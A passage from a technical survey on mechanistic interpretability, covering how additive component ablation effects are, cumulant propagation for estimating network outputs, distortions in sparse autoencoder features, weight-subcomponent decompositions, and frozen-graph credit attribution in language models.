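| 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 90% | 5% | 82% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 98% | 1% |

With 99% of heads intact, a linear fit explains 99.5% of the variance of a perfect AND, because two particular heads are almost never ablated together. An OR still looks non-additive, but its output rarely changes, so it adds almost nothing to the total variance. That is why the last column falls as well.

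COAR ablates 5% or 10% of components at a time and ProxySPEX ablates half, so the same network would tend to look more additive under COAR. Small ablations keep the model closer to its normal state, but they rarely remove both a head and its backup. Shah and colleagues fitted weights with 10% of filters ablated, then used them to predict the effects of larger ablations. The correlation between predicted and actual effects fell from 0.74 at 10% to 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%.

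## Neurons, learned features and parts of the weights

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 36,864 neurons. An interaction between two heads may come from only a few small parts of each. Dividing a model into the right smaller parts might make its interactions fewer and easier to describe.

### Passing cumulants from layer to layer

Ursell functions, under the name of cumulants, have also been put to practical use with neurons. Researchers use cumulant propagation to predict a network's average output without running it. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) introduced the method for circuits made of additions and multiplications. The researcher must know the distribution of the inputs. The method starts from the inputs' cumulants and calculates the cumulants of each later step in turn.

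Weighted sums are easy to handle because the Ursell function is linear in each variable. If a neuron's input is $z_r = \sum_i w_{ri}y_i$, where the $y_i$ are the activations of the previous layer, then

$$u(z_1,z_2,z_3) = \sum_{i,j,k} w_{1i}\,w_{2j}\,w_{3k}\;u(y_i,y_j,y_k).$$

Covariances therefore produce only covariances, and third-order cumulants produce only third-order cumulants.

The neurons' nonlinear response mixes the orders. Fischer, René and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*, work through the simple response $\phi(z) = z + z^2/2$. If $z$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average output is

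$$E[\phi(z)] = \mu + \tfrac12\mu^2 + \tfrac12\sigma^2,$$

so a second-order property of the input affects a first-order property of the output.

Their test task is a version of XOR with two inputs and two classes. In both classes, each input has mean 0 and variance 0.3, but the covariance between the inputs is 0.25 in one class and −0.25 in the other. If a neuron adds the two inputs, the sum has variance $0.3 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.1$ in the first class and 0.1 in the second, so the neuron's average output is 0.55 in the first and 0.05 in the second. The sum turns the difference in covariance into a difference in variance, which the nonlinearity turns into a difference in average output.

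This is also a small example of the generalised covariance of MacLeod and colleagues. If the two inputs came from separate samples, the neuron would average 0.3 in both classes. The generalised covariance is therefore 0.25 in one class and −0.25 in the other, and it accounts for the whole difference in the neuron's average between the classes.

### Dropping high orders

An exact calculation soon becomes impossible. With the quadratic response above, covariances after a layer depend on cumulants up to order four before it, so the average output after four layers depends on input cumulants up to order 16. Even at order four, a layer of 256 neurons has about 4.3 billion cumulants, counting every ordering. Practical algorithms therefore track cumulants up to some order $K$ and set the rest to zero.

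With $K = 1$, this replaces $E[XY]$ with $E[X]E[Y]$, which is the presumption of independence. For example, suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent standard normal variables and we want the average of $(z_1 + z_2)(1 + z_2)$. Multiplying the averages of the two factors gives $0 \times 1 = 0$. The true average is 1, because $z_2$ appears in both factors, and an algorithm that tracks covariances computes it correctly. At higher orders, setting $u(X,Y,Z)$ to zero gives a guess for $E[XYZ]$ based on the averages and covariances. Christiano and colleagues call this assuming "no n-way interactions". They offer it as a default guess, to be revised if someone notices a reason for the variables to be related, so a zero in this method is an assumption about the network rather than a finding.

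Researchers also can't freely choose which cumulants to keep. Suppose $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are copies of one variable with mean 0 and variance 1, and an algorithm tracks the covariance of $X$ with $Y$ and of $Y$ with $Z$, but treats the covariance of $X$ with $Z$ as zero. It then calculates the variance of $X - Y + Z$ as $3 - 2 - 2 = -1$, when the true value is 1. Christiano and colleagues had this problem when they tried to save time by tracking only selected covariances, and they did not solve it.

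### Random networks

Dropping high-order cumulants works best in wide networks with random weights, because each neuron's input is a sum of many small, weakly related terms. Such a sum is close to normally distributed, and a normal distribution's cumulants are zero beyond order two. Fischer and colleagues give the typical size of an order-$k$ cumulant in a layer of width $n$ as about $n^{1-k/2}$. For 256 neurons, this is 1/16 at order three and 1/256 at order four.

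Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, turned this into an algorithm that takes the weights of a particular network and estimates its average output. It can be more efficient than the standard approach of running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. The networks they study are stacks of MLP layers with random weights and normally distributed inputs.

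Much of the improvement came from treating repeated neurons separately. In a wide random network, the covariance of two different neurons is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, but a neuron's variance does not shrink with width. A truncated formula can therefore be accurate for cumulants of distinct neurons but wrong for those in which a neuron appears twice, such as $u(X,X,Y)$. Wu and colleagues calculate the cumulants of powers of the activations, such as $u(X^2,Y)$, and use them to recover the cumulants with repeated neurons. When $K$ is odd, they also track one summary number from the next order up. With both adjustments, the mean squared error fell in proportion to $1/n^K$, whereas without them it stopped falling as the networks got wider.

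For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, sampling in some cases needed over 100 times as much computation as the algorithm to reach the same error. With two hidden layers, it needed around 1,000 times as much. With eight, the algorithm had lost its advantage by $K = 4$ and did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations. The algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised its code.

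The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last nonlinearity with a threshold, so the average output became a probability. With about the computation needed for 5,695 samples, the algorithm's relative error stayed under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/5,695, although 5,695 samples would usually not include such an event.

All of this concerns untrained networks without attention. The calculation also produces an average output, not an attribution. The cumulants are intermediate steps, and a large third-order cumulant among three neurons doesn't show how much of the output depends on them.

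### Trained networks

Training makes the approximation less safe. Wu and colleagues belong to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to predict a network's behaviour from its weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the algorithm tracks the lowest-order departures from a normal distribution, but particular higher-order ones can matter much more in a trained network. ARC plans to give the algorithm some form of advice about which departures to track, which would change with each step of training. *competing with sampling*, a summary of an earlier ARC post, also mentions what it describes as preliminary progress on trained two-layer MLPs.

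Fischer and colleagues tested trained networks using only means and covariances. On the XOR task, they compared predicted and actual output distributions for 50 networks of each size. The error was larger after training and grew with depth, but remained modest. On images of handwritten digits, means and covariances captured most of the processing in the internal layers, while the first layer also used higher-order correlations between pixels.

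The XOR result has limited generality because its inputs came in four known clusters, whereas a language model's prompts do not come with a short list of clusters. Fischer and colleagues passed each cluster through the network separately and then combined the results. This removes the dependence that comes from belonging to the same cluster, as handling code prompts and prose prompts separately would.

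Total correlation, another way to look for dependent neurons, is the sum of the neurons' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. It is zero only if they are all independent, so it avoids the false zeros of the Ursell function. Some researchers group similar inputs, then use total correlation to find sets of neurons that vary together within each group. But it does not separate three-way from pairwise dependence. It is $3 - 2 = 1$ bit both for two fair coins and their product and for a coin recorded twice next to an unrelated coin. The third-order Ursell function is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

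### Learned features depend on the dictionary

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, each contributing its strength times a fixed direction. A transcoder uses features in a similar way to predict an MLP's output from its input. Neither method is trained with information about which features the model really uses. Both are trained to reconstruct accurately with few active features, and this distorts features that tend to occur together.

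*Merging* puts two signals into one feature. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Starbucks". An ordinary sparse autoencoder only adds features, so it can't distinguish a concept composed of "star" and "coffee" from the two merely occurring together, and it learns a single feature for the compound.

As the dictionary grows, a broad feature can *split* into several narrow ones. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that, in the extreme, a transcoder could give every training example its own feature.

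*Absorption* causes a general feature to stay off for some inputs it should cover. A feature for words beginning with S might stay off for "Starbucks" because the Starbucks feature already carries the information that the word begins with S.

These distortions change the Ursell functions. Suppose a model has one signal that is present on 30% of prompts, and a dictionary splits it into three features that are each active on a different 10% of prompts. No two features are ever active together, so the covariance of each pair is −0.01 and the third-order Ursell function is $2 \times 0.1^3 = 0.002$, even though the model does not have three separate parts.

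They also change the interactions found by ablation. Suppose two signals $x$ and $y$ both equal 1 on a prompt and that removing a feature subtracts whatever it carries. The table gives the interaction $I$ between the features for three possible outputs.

| Output | One feature for each signal | Two features, each carrying half of both signals | One merged feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x + y$ | 0 | 0 | No pair to test |
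| $xy$ | 1 | 1/2 | No pair to test |
| $x^2 + y^2$ | 0 | 1 | No pair to test |

The activation and the model are the same across each row. If the later computation is linear, the choice of dictionary does not matter. Otherwise, a different dictionary can create an interaction, or shrink an existing one or hide it inside a feature.

Koromilas and colleagues add products of features to the reconstruction, so a compound doesn't need its own entry. Across four language models, this improved the features' usefulness for classifying text by about 8% on average, with similar reconstruction error. The products describe how an activation differs from a plain sum of features, not how later layers respond to those features.

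### Measuring interactions between features

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured that response directly in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. They took the 16 most active features at one layer and token position of a prompt, kept each with probability one half, and left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the autoencoder did not reconstruct. They recorded the output for 384 random subsets, fitted an additive function and one with pair terms on 256 of them, and tested both on the remaining 128.

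Their main measure is the share of the output's variance that the additive function leaves unexplained. With enough data, this equals the share of variance in the Fourier coefficients for pairs and larger sets. The median was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, as expected, because the measure cannot be negative and almost any nonlinearity makes it positive. The sizes of the medians are more informative, and many were small. In the main comparison, of six tasks in each of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the additive function ranked new subsets with an average correlation of 0.978. Adding pair terms raised this to 0.996 and helped in all 18 cases.

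The more telling test replaced the 16 contributions with 16 mixtures of them that spanned the same directions and added up to the same total. The original features left less variance unexplained than the mixtures in all 18 cases. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median unexplained variance was 2.2% for the features and 12.0% for the mixtures.

When each part stays with probability one half, the altered activations have the same average and covariances for features as for mixtures. The comparison is therefore fair in an important respect, since the mixtures do not on average push the model further from its normal state. The later layers seem to behave more like $x^2 + y^2$ in the table than like $xy$, with much of their nonlinearity acting on one feature at a time. But random mixtures are a weak baseline, and the test doesn't show whether features interact less than heads or neurons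 do.

Some of the features' apparent additivity comes from which layer they are in. The unexplained share was smaller in late layers than in early ones in eight of nine comparisons, but it also fell for the mixtures, presumably because fewer nonlinear layers remain after a late layer. A more accurate autoencoder does not guarantee more additive features either. Across six autoencoders for the same layer of a smaller model, reconstruction error was nearly unrelated to how well an additive function predicted the effects of combinations.

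Steering was much less additive. It changes the model's behaviour by adding feature directions to the activations instead of removing what is already there. Ma and colleagues tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions in Llama-3.1 8B on 1,400 exam questions. The additive function left 64% of the variance unexplained, and the pairwise function left 39%. One possible reason is that adding several directions at once puts the model into states that no ordinary prompt produces.

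Splitting features into smaller parts does not make the effects add up exactly either. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides each feature's contribution into the part along the activations' main direction of variation and the rest, then removes the two parts separately and together. Over the 50 most important features, the loss increases from separate removal summed to 12% less than those from joint removal in Llama-3.1-8B and 12% more in Pythia-6.9B. Some of this mismatch may come from measuring effects in loss instead of logits.

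### Pairs of weight subcomponents

Bushnaq and colleagues decompose the weights instead of the activations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, each of which responds to one direction in the input activation and produces output along one direction. They trained this decomposition on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

During training, an auxiliary network marks which subcomponents matter on each input, and the output must stay nearly the same when any combination of the others is partly or wholly removed, including combinations that an adversary picks to change the output the most. If this goal were met perfectly, every subset interaction among the unneeded subcomponents would be zero as long as the needed ones were intact.

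This requirement also makes the method less likely to split one broad piece into several narrow ones, because leaving the unused narrow ones switched on would spoil the output. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders trained for comparison, the number in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary.

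The clearest interactions are in the attention scores, the products of queries and keys that go into the softmax. Let $a_c$ be how strongly the current token activates query subcomponent $c$, and $b_{c'}$ how strongly the token being attended to activates key subcomponent $c'$. For each head, the score is exactly

$$\text{score} = \sum_{c,c'} a_c\, M_{cc'}\, b_{c'},$$

where $M_{cc'}$ depends only on the weights and the distance between the tokens. Removing either member of a pair removes its whole term. The subset interaction between a query piece and a key piece is therefore the term itself, whatever else is intact. Two query pieces do not interact in the score at all, and there are no three-way terms.

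In the second layer, 15 query and 48 key subcomponents are in use, making 720 pairs. One query subcomponent responds to "is" and similar verbs, and one key subcomponent responds to "it". The term for this pair is large only when the current token is such a verb and an earlier token is "it", so together they detect phrases like "it is". Another pair directs attention to recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated query subcomponents, only ablating the one in this pair caused a large drop in that attention.

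The pair that directs attention to recent tokens works across several heads, and most attention subcomponents have weights in every head of their layer. A measured interaction between two heads of the same layer could therefore come from a single mechanism spread over both. This might explain some of the within-layer interactions that Butler and colleagues found in Llama, but nobody has tested this.

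The decomposition into a sum stops at the attention scores, because the softmax and the MLP neurons are nonlinear. For the MLPs, Bushnaq and colleagues give only a rough index of interaction, which multiplies how much two subcomponents write to the same neurons by how often both are strongly active at the same token. Most values were small, and many of the large ones belonged to related subcomponents or to a few that interact with nearly all the others. But the index measures only the opportunity to interact. Two subcomponents could score highly even if the neurons they share respond almost linearly, and the index doesn't measure any effect on the output.

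### What frozen graphs hide

Another approach removes the nonlinearities by holding them fixed. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, run a model once, record its attention patterns, neuron activations and LayerNorm divisors, and treat them as constants. The model then becomes a graph of linear connections, and their algorithm, UNPACK, passes credit backwards through it:

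1. Give each component credit for its direct contribution to the chosen logit.
2. Divide a head's credit among the tokens it attended to, and an MLP's credit among its neurons.
3. Divide each of these shares among the earlier components that wrote the relevant input. For a head, a third goes through the keys, a third through the queries and a third through the values.
4. Repeat until all the credit reaches the token embeddings.

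The graph recovers much of the IOI circuit from ordinary runs, without patching. An S-inhibition head typically ranked first among the heads feeding the name movers' queries, as expected from Wang and colleagues' account, but the S-inhibition heads had a median rank of only 10 among those feeding the keys. Connection strengths also predicted the damage from cutting one component's output off from later attention or MLP layers, with rank correlations within layers of 0.72 to 0.96 in five models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

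The paper calls these strengths interaction scores, but they measure how strongly one component feeds another, not whether effects add. Suppose two heads each add 1 to the input of a later component, whose output is then 4. With only one head intact, that output might be 0, 2 or 4, which would make the pair AND-like, additive or OR-like. A frozen graph contains only the run with both heads intact, so it credits each head with 2 in all three cases. The tests above can't reveal this problem either, because they cut off one component at a time.

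Queries and keys raise the same difficulty. An attention score depends on both, so the credit for it is joint, and the division into equal thirds is a convention. Bushnaq and colleagues' pair terms keep the credit joint, while the frozen graph splits it up.

Credit is also lost when contributions cancel. If one component contributes 5 and another −4, dividing each by their sum would give them 500% and −400% of the credit. To prevent this, UNPACK never divides by less than 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values, here 7.2. The shares become 69% and −56%, so most of the credit disappears. Such cancellation is common on the IOI task, where the negative name movers counteract the name movers.

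Even for single components, credit and causal effect can differ. Components in the first layer received high credit on nearly every prompt. To check whether they mattered for the task, Chen, Plaat and van Stein compared IOI prompts, which repeat a name, with prompts that contain three different names. Without the repeated name, heads from the known circuit in the third to seventh layers appeared among the recovered connections 30 to 70 percentage points less often. First-layer components appeared about as often in both sets, so they seem to act like a constant that the model adds on any prompt. Separating such components from those that matter for the task requires a second set of prompts that differs only in the task, and Chen, Plaat and van Stein had no such set for the task of completing a span of years.
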